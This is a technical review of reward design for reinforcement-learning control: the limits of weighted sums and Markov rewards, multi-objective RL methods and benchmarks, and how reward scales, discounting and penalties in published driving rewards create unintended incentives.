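Their setting has $k$ Markov rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$, one for each objective. The engineer has a rule that takes the expected returns $J_1, \dots, J_k$ of every policy and ranks all the policies, possibly with ties. Skalse and Abate proved that if any single Markov reward produces the same ranking, on the same plant and with the same discount factor, then a weighted sum

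$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,R_i(s,a)$$

produces it too. A ranking that no weighted sum can reproduce is therefore out of reach for every other Markov reward as well.

The proof rests on the fact that expected return is linear in how often a policy does each thing. Let $m_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. Then for any Markov reward

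$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,m_\pi(s,a).$$

The engineer's rule uses only the $k$ expected returns, so it must rank two policies with the same $k$ values equally, and the single reward must give them equal returns. So $J$ cannot change when the visit counts change but $J_1, \dots, J_k$ do not. A linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of $J_1, \dots, J_k$. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining the preferences of several people into those of a group.

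Skalse and Abate examined four ranking rules that an engineer might well want and showed that, except in some trivial cases, no single Markov reward reproduces any of them.

| Rule | Cruise-control example | When one reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Compare gap-keeping first and use speed only to break ties | The other objectives are constant, or they rank policies exactly as the first does or exactly in reverse |
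| Best worst case | Compare policies by their lowest score on any objective | One objective has the lowest score for every policy |
| Number of thresholds met | Count how many of the targets for gap, speed and effort the car reaches | No threshold separates one policy from another |
| Maximise one objective subject to another | Drive as fast as possible while the average gap score stays above a limit | Both objectives rank policies alike, every policy meets the limit, or none exceeds it |

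Three of these rules rank the balanced policy first among the original three policies. Its lowest score is 4, while each extreme policy's is 0. It is the only one that meets the threshold of 3 on both objectives, and it is the fastest of those that score at least 3 for smoothness. Strict priority instead selects the extreme policy that scores best on the more important objective.

However, all four rules compare averages. If the list includes the coin flip, it beats the balanced policy on worst case and on speed subject to smoothness, and ties with it on the number of thresholds met. These rules would not satisfy an engineer who wants every run to be acceptable either, so keeping the objectives separate does not remove the problem if the method still averages over runs.

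Skalse and Abate have another theorem about individual runs. A cautious person may prefer a certain 5 points to a coin flip for 11 or 0, although the coin flip averages 5.5. Economists describe such caution with a curved utility function $f$, which makes each extra point worth less than the one before. An engineer might hope to find a second reward whose return in every run is $f$ of the original return. Skalse and Abate proved that if two Markov rewards put all conceivable runs in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then their returns satisfy

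$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a, \qquad b > 0.$$

The second reward can only rescale and shift the original return, and neither change affects the choice between a guaranteed 5 and the coin flip. This counts against Silver and colleagues' claim that a single reward can represent risk-averse preferences.

The claim can still hold if the state contains more information. Skalse and Abate point out that the theorem need not hold in a plant where only one route leads to each state, because the state then reveals the whole run so far. An engineer can get a similar effect by adding running totals to the state. In the three-policy example, the state could include the points scored so far for speed and for smoothness, and the controller could get a reward of 1 at the end of the run if both totals are at least 3. The balanced policy would get 1 every time, while the two extremes and the coin flip would get nothing.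 This reward is a single number and is Markov on the larger state, but it gives the learner no guidance until the run is over.

Another kind of requirement concerns what the controller could do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example of always being able to return to the start. Similarly, a car might be required to always be able to stop before hitting the vehicle ahead. For any one plant, an engineer can work out which states satisfy such a requirement and reward the learner for staying in them. But no fixed reward works on every plant unless the requirement does not depend on the plant. For example, a reward based on the safe states for a dry road will be wrong on a wet one.

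### The monitoring problem

Weights can also fail when the requirements are about averages. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a robot that patrols three regions. From $R_0$ it must move to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible in $R_0$. The best it can do is spend a third of its time in each region, by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at every step.

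The reward is 1 for each step in $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ for each step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step in $R_2$. (Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also subtract a constant, which does not change the ranking.) The table covers every choice of weights.

| Weights | Behaviour that earns the most | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to $R_0$ at every second step | $R_1$ and $R_2$ get half the time between them but need two thirds |
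| $\lambda_1 > 1$ and $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2$ | Stay in $R_1$ | $R_2$ gets no time |
| $\lambda_2 > 1$ and $\lambda_2 > \lambda_1$ | Stay in $R_2$ | $R_1$ gets no time |
| $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 > 1$ | Keep out of $R_0$ | $R_0$ gets no time, although a third is possible |
| $\lambda_1 = 1 > \lambda_2$ | Keep out of $R_2$ | $R_2$ gets no time |
| $\lambda_2 = 1 > \lambda_1$ | Keep out of $R_1$ | $R_1$ gets no time |
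| $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ | Anything | Every policy earns the same |

The published argument does not cover the ties in the fourth, fifth and sixth rows, but the table shows that they also fail. Only the last row allows the required behaviour, but its reward is useless for training because it is 1 at every step whatever the robot does.

The weights in that last row are nevertheless mathematically correct. A standard way to solve a constrained problem is to move each constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier. With both multipliers at 1, the best value of the combined objective is one third, which is exactly the largest share of time that $R_0$ can have under the constraints. But the multipliers do not identify the policy that achieves this share within the constraints. Szepesvári explains that a problem with one Markov reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. If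 every deterministic policy violates the constraints or falls short of the best constrained result, the correct multipliers can only make good and bad policies tie. He compares this to playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often. Every strategy breaks even, so knowing the opponent's strategy does not help you choose your own.

The robot can spend exactly two steps in six in each region without behaving randomly, by repeating the route $R_0, R_1, R_1, R_0, R_2, R_2$. To do this it has to remember its position in the cycle, which the three-region state does not record. If that position is added to the state, a reward of 0 for the next step on the route and −1 for any other step makes the route optimal. However, the engineer has to work out the route before writing this reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues provide the memory in a more general way,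 by adding multipliers to the state and adjusting them while the robot operates.

### Does the whole ranking matter?

The method used for the route also works for other policies. Skalse and Abate concede that some Markov reward makes any deterministic stationary policy optimal, meaning any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The reward is 0 for that action and −1 for any other. If the balanced policy from the earlier example is deterministic and stationary, a single reward number can therefore make it optimal, although that number will not be a weighted sum of speed and smoothness. Their theorem about weighted sums thus depends on requiring the reward to reproduce the entire ranking of policies, not just to rank the right one first.

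Skalse and Abate require the reward to match the whole ranking of policies because learners seldom find the optimal policy in a complex task, so the ranking of suboptimal policies also matters. The chemical reactor experiment supports them on this point, since at most one of its four algorithms can have found the optimum. But an engineer doesn't need an exact match. If two policies both crash the car, it makes no practical difference which one the reward ranks higher.

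Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied a more modest demand. The designer only divides the policies into acceptable and unacceptable, and the reward has to give every acceptable policy a higher return than every unacceptable one. Even this is sometimes impossible. The following example adapts one of theirs. A plant runs for two hours, and its pump must run in exactly one of them. The state records only which hour it is. Write $a_{on}$ and $a_{off}$ for the rewards in the first hour, and $b_{on}$ and $b_{off}$ for those in the second, with any discount included. Then

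$$(a_{on} + b_{off}) + (a_{off} + b_{on}) = (a_{on} + b_{on}) + (a_{off} + b_{off}).$$

The left side is the sum of the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the sum of the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, but the two sides are always equal.

Memory solves this problem too. If the state in the second hour also shows whether the pump has already run, the reward can depend on that. An engineer who doesn't mind which hour the pump runs in could also choose one and reward that. For small plants with a known model, Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But a car or a reactor has a continuous range of states, and nobody can list its acceptable policies in advance.

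### The axioms behind the hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues asked which preferences a Markov reward can represent, and found an exact answer. Their preferences apply to histories, meaning complete records of what the controller observed and did, and to lotteries that produce different histories with known probabilities. One policy is better than another if, from some point in time onwards, the engineer always prefers the histories it produces. On this understanding, a Markov reward and a discount factor, which may vary from step to step, represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

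- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the engineer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an engineer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the engineer prefers A to B, then mixing both with the same chance of C does not change the preference.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
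- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by that step's discount factor. It can shrink the difference but cannot reverse it.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under uncertainty. The fifth is new, and the engineer's preference about the pump violates it. The engineer wants the pump off in the second hour if it ran in the first, and on if it did not, so changing the first step reverses the preference.

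Constrained problems break independence and continuity. Suppose a car may average at most one gap violation per run and should otherwise be as fast as possible. A brisk policy scores 10 for speed with two violations, and a cautious one scores 4 with none. The engineer prefers the cautious policy because the brisk one exceeds the limit. Now suppose each policy is used in only half the runs, and the car stays parked in the rest, scoring 0 with no violations. The brisk mixture averages 5 for speed and meets the limit with one violation, while the cautious mixture averages only 2. The engineer now prefers the brisk mixture, and this reversal violates independence.

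Continuity fails once we include a moderate policy that scores 6 with exactly one violation. This policy is better than the cautious one, which is better than the brisk one, so continuity requires some lottery between moderate and brisk to be exactly as good as cautious. But any lottery with even a tiny chance of brisk averages more than one violation, which makes it worse than cautious. With no chance of brisk, the lottery is just the moderate policy, which is better than cautious.

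The hypothesis may not be at fault here. The reversal happens because the limit applies to an average. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that mixing in a safe option can therefore make an unacceptable strategy acceptable. Few engineers would want to let a car tailgate on some days because it stays parked on others. If they instead ask for the lowest possible probability of a violation and use speed only to break ties, independence holds and only continuity fails. A large enough weight on the probability of a violation can then reproduce the order for any finite set of policies. For example, if speed scores range from 0 to 10 and unequal violation probabilities differ by at least 0.01, any weight above 1,000 is enough.

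Having several objectives is therefore not enough to refute the reward hypothesis. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude more cautiously in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who writes a goal as a Markov reward accepts all five axioms and should ask whether they suit the goal. The completeness axiom, for instance, requires a definite judgement between any two outcomes, however hard they are to compare. The five axioms may also not be final. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe the way Bowling and colleagues compare policies as one natural choice among others, and expect further work to explore the alternatives.

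### Conventional controllers also minimise one number

The single reward number cannot be the whole explanation, because conventional controllers also optimise a single number and do not always fail in the same way. Linear-quadratic control combines all the engineer's goals into one weighted cost function, and model predictive control minimises a cost function at every step. In the parking task of the nine-system benchmark, falsification searches never made the model predictive controller violate hard safety, while both learned controllers failed every trial.

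Model predictive control is only partial evidence for this, because it can impose limits, such as a minimum gap, outside its cost function. Its success is therefore compatible with the view that safety does not belong in a single reward number. Four of the nine benchmark systems used some form of PID controller, which does not minimise a cost function while it runs.

Linear-quadratic control is the better test, since its cost contains every requirement and it has no separate limits. One reason it works is that its trade-off curve has no inward dents, so the weights can reach every efficient compromise. On a linear plant, the deviations depend linearly on the commands, and each squared penalty is a convex function of them. Averaging two command sequences from the same starting state, step by step, therefore gives a result that costs no more on any objective than the average of the two original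 costs. A compromise scoring (4, 4) between (10, 0) and (0, 10) would never be efficient, because blending the extremes would give at least (5, 5) in every run, without choosing between them at random. Parking is different because averaging a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right can produce a path that hits it.

The other reason is that the engineer does not rely on the cost function to express the requirements. Linear-quadratic design produces the exact optimum for given weights, so the cost function's ranking of the other controllers does not matter. The engineer checks the result for overshoot and settling time, changes the weights if necessary and immediately computes a new controller. With a learned controller, too much overshoot may mean that the weights are wrong or that training stopped short of the optimum, and the engineer may have to train several more times to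 find out which.

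## The view that objectives should be kept separate and traded off after training

With a weighted sum, an engineer who dislikes the result has to change the weights and train again. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning want to avoid this. In their approach the plant returns a list of rewards, one for each objective, and every policy has a list of expected returns:

$$\mathbf{r}_t = (r_t^1, \dots, r_t^k), \qquad \mathbf{J}(\pi) = (J_1(\pi), \dots, J_k(\pi)).$$

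The learner produces policies for a whole range of trade-offs, and the engineer chooses among them after seeing what each one achieves.

One way to keep objectives separate is to train many policies. *MORL4PC* (Kotecha, Bloor and colleagues, 2025) did this for a simulated chemical reactor. The two objectives were the error in concentration and a cost made up of heat and emergency shutdowns. An evolutionary algorithm recombined and altered the parameters of a population of neural networks, favouring networks that no other dominated. In a simulation of fouling, a build-up of material that weakens heat transfer, switching between policies as the fouling grew gave a much smaller error than keeping one policy, at nearly the same cost. The objectives were only partly separated, because the cost objective still added heat and shutdowns with fixed coefficients.

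### A policy that takes the weights as an input

The alternative is a single network that receives the preferred weights along with the state. Researchers call this a preference-conditioned policy. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025), in *AMOR*, trained one to make simulated characters and a robot copy recorded movements. They used seven reward terms, which covered joint angles, body position, velocity and smoothness. Training works as follows:

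1. At the start of each run, the program draws seven random weights that add up to 1.
2. At every time step, the policy receives the state and the weights and chooses an action. The simulator returns seven rewards.
3. The critic predicts seven separate returns. It also needs the weights as an input, because they affect how the policy will behave later in the run.
4. The algorithm computes an advantage for each reward term, multiplies each by its weight and adds the results. If the total is positive, it makes the action more likely under those weights.

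Suppose a certain acceleration in cruise control has an advantage of +2 for speed and −1 for distance. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the total is +0.5, so the policy learns to accelerate. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the total is −0.4, so the same network learns to avoid that acceleration when given those weights.

After training, the engineer runs the network with many weights, plots the returns, discards the dominated results and picks a setting. Alegre and colleagues tuned the weights this way to transfer difficult movements to a physical robot. They note that smoothness usually needs a much higher weight on real hardware than in simulation, which an engineer may discover only after training. The method gives a learned controller some of the convenience of linear-quadratic design, where new weights immediately produce a new controller.

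A network trained to cover every trade-off might handle each one worse than a network trained for that trade-off alone. *PCHC* (2026), a study of humanoid walking and fall recovery, tested this by comparing its conditioned policy with policies trained with fixed weights, and reported that the conditioned policy was just as effective.

### Hypervolume

Researchers usually compare sets of policies by hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that a set dominates, bounded by a fixed reference point. With two objectives, each policy covers a rectangle from the reference point to the policy's returns. The hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, with overlaps counted once.

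Take the fast policy (10, 0) and the smooth policy (0, 10) from the earlier three-policy example, with a reference point of (−1, −1). Their rectangles measure 11 by 1 and 1 by 11 and overlap in a square of area 1, so

$$HV = 11 + 11 - 1 = 21.$$

Adding the balanced policy (4, 4) raises the hypervolume by 76%, to 37. If the reference point is (−10, −10) instead, the same policy raises the hypervolume by only 5%, from 300 to 316. A distant reference point can therefore make a valuable compromise appear to add very little.

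### The Chebyshev rule

Turning a list of returns into one number is called scalarisation, and a weighted sum is the linear kind. Chebyshev scalarisation starts from an ideal point $z$, which is slightly better on every objective than any policy can achieve. It selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest:

$$\min_\pi\; \max_i\; w_i\,\bigl(z_i - J_i(\pi)\bigr).$$

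Suppose the ideal point is (10, 10) and both weights are 0.5. The largest weighted shortfall is then 5 for both the fast and smooth policies and 3 for the balanced policy. Minimizing this shortfall selects the balanced policy, which no weighted sum with positive weights would select.

The same approach works for any policy on the Pareto front. If each weight is inversely proportional to the policy's shortfall on that objective, all its weighted shortfalls are equal. Another policy could then have a smaller maximum weighted shortfall only if it were better on every objective, and no policy is better on every objective than one on the front. This holds whatever the front's shape, including where it curves inward.

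The Chebyshev rule compares averages, like the ranking rules in the previous section, so it still selects the coin flip between fast and smooth, whose largest weighted shortfall is only 2.5.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, studied finite plants where the policy may act at random, so the front has no dents. Weighted sums are awkward even then, because the best policy can still jump from one extreme to the other, and with equal weights all mixtures of the fast and smooth policies tie. Kubo and colleagues instead maximise a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule,

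$$u = -\tau \log \sum_{i} \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - J_i)}{\tau}\right),$$

which approaches the original as $\tau$ shrinks to zero. They proved that each set of positive weights then selects exactly one combination of returns, and that some set of weights selects each point on the front. As long as no weight gets too close to zero, small changes in the weights produce only small changes in the returns.

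### Deep Sea Treasure and Four-Room

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tested the two kinds of scalarisation on small simulated tasks. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine looks for treasure and loses a point for every step, but more distant treasures are worth more. The Pareto front has ten trade-offs and curves inwards, so a weighted sum should find only the two ends.

Shah and Jeewa trained a learner with 11 sets of weights for each kind of scalarisation. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which needs no weights because it learns many undominated trade-offs at once and stores their returns in a table. They averaged the results over 10 random seeds.

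| Method | Trade-offs found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True Pareto front | 10 | 801.84 |

As expected, the linear method found only the nearest and the most valuable treasure. The Chebyshev result is disappointing, since the rule can in principle select all ten trade-offs. One likely reason is that the learner applied the rule at each step to the returns still to come. A weighted sum can be split into past and future returns, so what the submarine has already earned does not affect the best next action, but the largest shortfall depends on both together. Shah and Jeewa also saw both scalarised learners find trade-offs during training and then lose them.

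The hypervolumes reflect little of the difference. The reference point was a treasure value of 0 and a penalty of 50, but the policy that fetches the most valuable treasure has a discounted penalty of only 8.64. That policy alone covers about 96% of the true front's hypervolume, so the other nine trade-offs hardly affect the score.

In Four-Room, an agent collects three kinds of objects, each a separate objective. The linear method did better, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49 for Chebyshev. It also found more trade-offs, 12 against 9 in Shah and Jeewa's table but 14 against 11 in their text. The true front is unknown, so nobody can tell how many trade-offs both methods missed. Pareto Q-learning could not run because its table would have needed too many combinations of states and actions. A car or a reactor would present the same problem, so the method that did best on the small task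 is not an option for them.

### Results in continuous control

For continuous commands, researchers mostly use preference-conditioned neural networks. Kubo and colleagues ranked several methods by hypervolume on eight simulated robot tasks. Among methods that learn a model of the robot, their smoothed Chebyshev method had an average rank of 1.25, compared with 1.75 for the linear version and 3.00 for a third method. Among methods without a model, the smoothed Chebyshev method tied with another at 2.00, ahead of the linear version at 2.75. They left out part of their algorithm in these tests because that part was hard to keep stable with continuous actions.

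The ranks suggest a modest gain over weighted sums, though they do not show how large the differences were. A modest gain would make sense if, as Alegre and colleagues say, the fronts in continuous robot control are typically convex. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) kept the weighted sum but changed where in training the objectives are combined, and also encouraged the policy to behave differently under different weights. On a simulated humanoid with two objectives, this method reached a hypervolume of 403,000, compared with 208,000 for the best earlier method, so on that task, at least, the weighted sum was not what had limited earlier methods.

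*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, an October 2026 study, is closer to industrial control. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed trained one policy for the powertrain of a heavy hybrid truck, whose engine charges a battery. The weights covered six objectives: fuel, battery ageing, catalyst ageing, nitrogen oxide emissions, ammonia emissions and a measure of the catalyst's condition. The battery also had to finish each trip within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge. This requirement had its own penalty outside the six weights, so the engineer could not trade it away by changing them.

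Rownak and colleagues tested the policy with 32 sets of weights on six driving cycles and repeated the training ten times. They compared it with a conditioned policy trained with a critic, which their method does not use, and with seven policies trained separately for fixed weights. The table shows how many settings met the battery requirement. For the conditioned policies, this number is an average over the ten training runs.

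| Driving cycle | New method (of 32) | With a critic (of 32) | Separate policies (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty transient | 23.2 | 15.9 | 3 |
| Repeated highway | 31.9 | 25.0 | 5 |
| Recorded route 1 | 31.7 | 27.9 | 6 |
| Recorded route 2 | 31.6 | 30.6 | 5 |
| Monitoring cycle, not used in training | 28.5 | 28.1 | 5 |
| Recorded route 3, not used in training | 26.7 | 5.1 | 3 |

One training run of the new method therefore gave more usable trade-offs than seven separate runs. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of conditioning, because the new method also had a safeguard that kept the battery penalty from fading during training, which the separate policies lacked. Six of the seven separate policies also put all their weight on a single cost, which few engineers would do. The quality of the trade-offs, measured by hypervolume, varied widely across the ten training runs and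 was less dependable than the battery charge.

Seeing the trade-offs can also help an engineer learn which weights matter. In these results, fuel cost varied by only about 1% across the 32 settings, so its weight hardly mattered. The strongest conflict was between nitrogen oxide emissions and catalyst ageing. An engineer who had to fix the weights before training might not have known this.

### The weighted sum inside the policy

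The conditioned policies of Alegre, Ambadkar, Rownak and their colleagues all still use a weighted sum. For each setting of the weights, the policy is trained to maximize one weighted reward, so the previous section's theorem about weighted sums applies to every setting. Conditioning means that searching through the weights takes much less computation, but it cannot find a policy that isn't optimal for any weights.

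Rownak and colleagues point out that weighted sums miss no trade-offs when policies may act at random. But they tested their trained policy without randomness, so the guarantee does not cover it.

The policy may also fail to follow the weights it receives. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compared a conditioned policy with ordinary policies that had no weight input in three video games. In two of the games, an ordinary policy had the higher hypervolume even though it could not be steered. The paper therefore recommends measuring the rank correlation between each weight and the matching return, which is 1 if a higher weight always brings a higher return and −1 if it always brings a lower one. In Tetris, the conditioned policy's correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. In Snake, one of the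 three was −0.66, so raising that weight tended to lower the matching return. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in simulated humanoids, where changing the weight on one aspect of walking also altered others.

### Many objectives

The number of possible trade-offs grows rapidly with the number of objectives. A grid of weights in steps of 0.1 has 11 points for two objectives, 66 for three, 3,003 for six and more than three million for sixteen. Training a separate policy for each point soon becomes impossible, and a single policy conditioned on the weights is trained on only a small sample of them. On a building-control task with nine objectives, three of the five earlier methods that Ambadkar and colleagues tested had not finished after five days.

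Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that most benchmarks have only two to four objectives. They simulated traffic lights at a junction with sixteen incoming lanes and treated the waiting time in each lane as an objective. During training, their method compressed the sixteen rewards into four:

$$\mathbf{r}' = A\,\mathbf{r}, \qquad A_{ji} > 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{16} A_{ji} = 1.$$

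Each of the four new rewards is a weighted average of all sixteen originals. A second network is trained to reconstruct the sixteen from the four, to help $A$ preserve as much information as possible. The weights, which are the entries of $A$, must be positive so that an efficient policy for the four rewards is also efficient for the sixteen. With positive weights, any policy that was at least as good in every lane and better in one would also be better on all four averages.

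Park and Sung's method achieved a hypervolume 37.9 times that of the same learner with all sixteen rewards. When they dropped the positivity condition, the hypervolume fell to zero. The ratio is less dramatic than it sounds, because hypervolume in sixteen dimensions multiplies sixteen lengths together, and making each length about a quarter longer would be enough to produce it.

The compression also limits the engineer's choice. Every setting of the four new weights corresponds to a mixture of the four rows of $A$, so an engineer can favour one lane only if some row already does. Park and Sung expect compression to work because objectives are often correlated, as waiting times at one junction are likely to be. A controller's safety, energy use and wear may be less correlated.

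Other results suggest that many objectives can be manageable even without compression. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a resource-allocation benchmark, a conditioned policy with twenty objectives still followed its weights fairly well, with an ordering score of 0.89, though the objectives were deliberately simple. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) proves that in finite problems, the data needed to serve every weighted sum grows only with the logarithm of the number of objectives. By that formula, going from two objectives to sixteen roughly doubles the data. The proof assumes a simulator that can try any action in any state, and it does not show that a neural network can learn all the resulting policies.

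### Choosing among the policies

Someone still has to pick a trade-off. Park and Sung observe that researchers have studied users' preferences far less than learning algorithms, and usually assume that somebody will supply the weights. An engineer can compare trade-offs between two objectives on a curve, but comparing six costs across 32 settings is much harder.

Requirements can make it easier to choose a setting, because an engineer can test every setting for overshoot, settling time and minimum distance, even if none of these was a reward, and discard those that fail. But a Pareto front of average returns does not show which settings are safe, and possibly none are. If operators can change the weights while the plant is running, a falsification search also has to vary the weights, because a sudden change between two safe settings could cause a violation.

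## The view that the weights are at fault: how one requirement overshadows another

The weights determine how much of one requirement a controller can give up for a gain in another without losing reward, whether an engineer fixes them before training or picks them from a range afterwards. With a weight of 1 on speed and 2 on distance, a car's reward stays the same if it intrudes half a metre further on the safe distance for each metre per second it gains. One requirement overshadows another when the weights let the controller earn more reward by neglecting the other, and a controller that does so is following its reward correctly. Engineers seldom intend such trade-offs, which arise from units, how often events happen, discounting and the rules for ending a run.

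### Differences in scale

Quantities in different units can differ by orders of magnitude before anyone has thought about their importance. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed published rewards for automated driving, including one for the CARLA driving simulator that adds up five terms:

| Change | Points |
|---|---|
| One metre of progress towards the goal | +1 |
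| Speeding up by 1 km/h | +0.05 |
| Collision damage rising from none to the maximum | −0.00002 |
| The car moving wholly onto the sidewalk | −2 |
| The car moving wholly into the opposite lane | −2 |

The worst possible damage therefore cancels out the reward for only 0.02 millimetres of progress. A car that drives 500 m towards its goal and then wrecks itself scores about 500, while a parked car scores 0. The only real deterrent is that a crash ends the run, so the car gets no further reward.

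Dividing each reward term by a typical maximum removes differences in scale that come only from the choice of units. The balance between the terms can still shift, because they rarely stay near their maxima.

### Rare violations and distant harm

The return adds up rewards over time, so a penalty matters in proportion to how often the controller incurs it. A penalty of 100 at one step in a thousand costs 0.1 per step on average. If following more closely gains the car 0.2 per step, the violations are worth it. In general, a violation with probability $p$ per step deters a gain of $g$ per step only if the penalty $P$ satisfies

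$$P > \frac{g}{p}.$$

For a gain of 0.2, the penalty must exceed 200 if the violation happens once in a thousand steps, and 20,000 if it happens once in 100,000.

Small rewards at every step can also add up to more than a large penalty. Another reward in the review gave the smaller of $v$ and $10 - v$ every tenth of a second, where $v$ is the speed in m/s, and subtracted 10 for a collision. A car driving at 5 m/s gains enough reward in about 0.2 seconds to offset the collision penalty.

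Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example with whole trips. A successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4,$$

so the reward ranks it above a parked car. The two tie only when the car crashes on one trip in six. To make parking preferable to one crash in 10,000 trips, the crash penalty would have to exceed 99,990.

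Knox and colleagues applied this kind of test to real rewards. They examined 19 publications, ten of them in detail, and nine of those ten gave enough information to estimate the return of a parked car and of a car that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return, though one of the seven was for a racing video game. For the other two, they calculated how many kilometres per collision would give driving the same return as staying parked. Even under the stricter of the two, driving would score at least as well as staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States.

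One practical reason to set a low crash penalty is that a controller crashes constantly early in training, and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

Discounting weakens penalties further. At the usual discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 100 that lies 300 steps ahead counts for 4.9. One driving controller in the review used a factor of 0.9 and time steps of 0.1 seconds. Its penalty of 100 for hitting a vehicle counted for about 4 when the impact was three seconds away, while the same reward function also rewarded speed, measured in km/h, at every step.

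The discount applies per step, so the sampling time also affects the balance. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after 69 steps, which is 2.3 seconds for a controller that acts every 33 milliseconds and 138 seconds for one that acts every 2 seconds. The review includes examples of both. An engineer who changes the time step from $\Delta t$ to $\Delta t'$ can preserve the balance by changing the discount factor to $\gamma^{\Delta t'/\Delta t}$. Even then, wear that shows up months later has practically no weight, so the reward has to include a penalty for it when the controller causes it.

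### Rewards that favour inaction or an early end

A reward made only of costs can never exceed zero. If standing still costs little, the learner has no reason to do anything else, as happened with the penalty-only driving reward in the *DriveMind* study. If standing still is expensive, the cheapest option may be to end the run. Suppose every step costs 1, a full run lasts 500 steps, and a crash costs 50 and ends the run. Crashing immediately scores −50. Driving carefully to the end scores −500, or about −99 with a discount factor of 0.99. With $n$ steps left and a cost of $c$ per step, the crash penalty has to exceed

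$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

before continuing becomes the better choice. A bonus for every step survived removes this incentive but can create the opposite one, to circle near the goal without ever reaching it.

One of the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined subtracted 50 points for a collision and 50 for running out of time. A parked car eventually runs out of time, so it loses as many points as one that crashes. One of the two rewards that ranked parking above crashing instead subtracted 10 points for a collision and 0.01 per step, so a car that stayed parked for a 20-second run lost only 1 point.

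### The steady offset

A reward can also pay a controller to stop slightly short of its target. Let the error be $e$ and its cost $(e/10)^2$, and suppose each unit of tolerated error saves an amount $b$ on something else, such as energy. Apart from a constant, the total cost is

$$C(e) = \left(\frac{e}{10}\right)^2 - b\,e, \qquad \frac{dC}{de} = \frac{e}{50} - b.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best error of $50b$. If $b$ is 0.02, the ideal controller under this reward settles one unit away from the target. The squared penalty is almost flat near zero error, so allowing a small error adds very little penalty while immediately improving the other term in the reward. Multiplying the error term by $w$ reduces the offset to $50b/w$ but does not eliminate it.

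An absolute penalty, $|e|/10$, behaves differently because its slope does not shrink to zero near the target. The best error is zero as long as $b$ is below 0.1. Above that value, a larger error gives a higher reward until no further saving is possible.

Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, measured steady-state offsets in adaptive cruise control. The vehicle ahead drove at a constant speed, and the reward penalised gap error, effort and jerk. They compared DDPG with a numerical optimiser that computed the best commands directly.

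| Method | Final gap error (m) |
|---|---|
| Optimiser, squared penalties | 0.00000045 |
| DDPG, squared penalties | 0.27 |
| DDPG, absolute penalties | 0.0029 |
| DDPG, squared penalties plus accumulated error | 0.0073 or 0.0092 |

Once both vehicles travel at the same speed, a wrong gap doesn't reduce any other penalty, so $b$ is zero and the derivation predicts no offset, which the optimiser confirms. DDPG's 27-centimetre offset is therefore a failure of learning, but the shape of the reward made it likely. The gap term was $\frac{1}{3}(e/15)^2$, so an error of 0.27 m added a penalty of about 0.0001 per step, or 0.065 over a 600-step run with a total penalty of 9.24. With an absolute penalty, the same error would have added 56 times as much.

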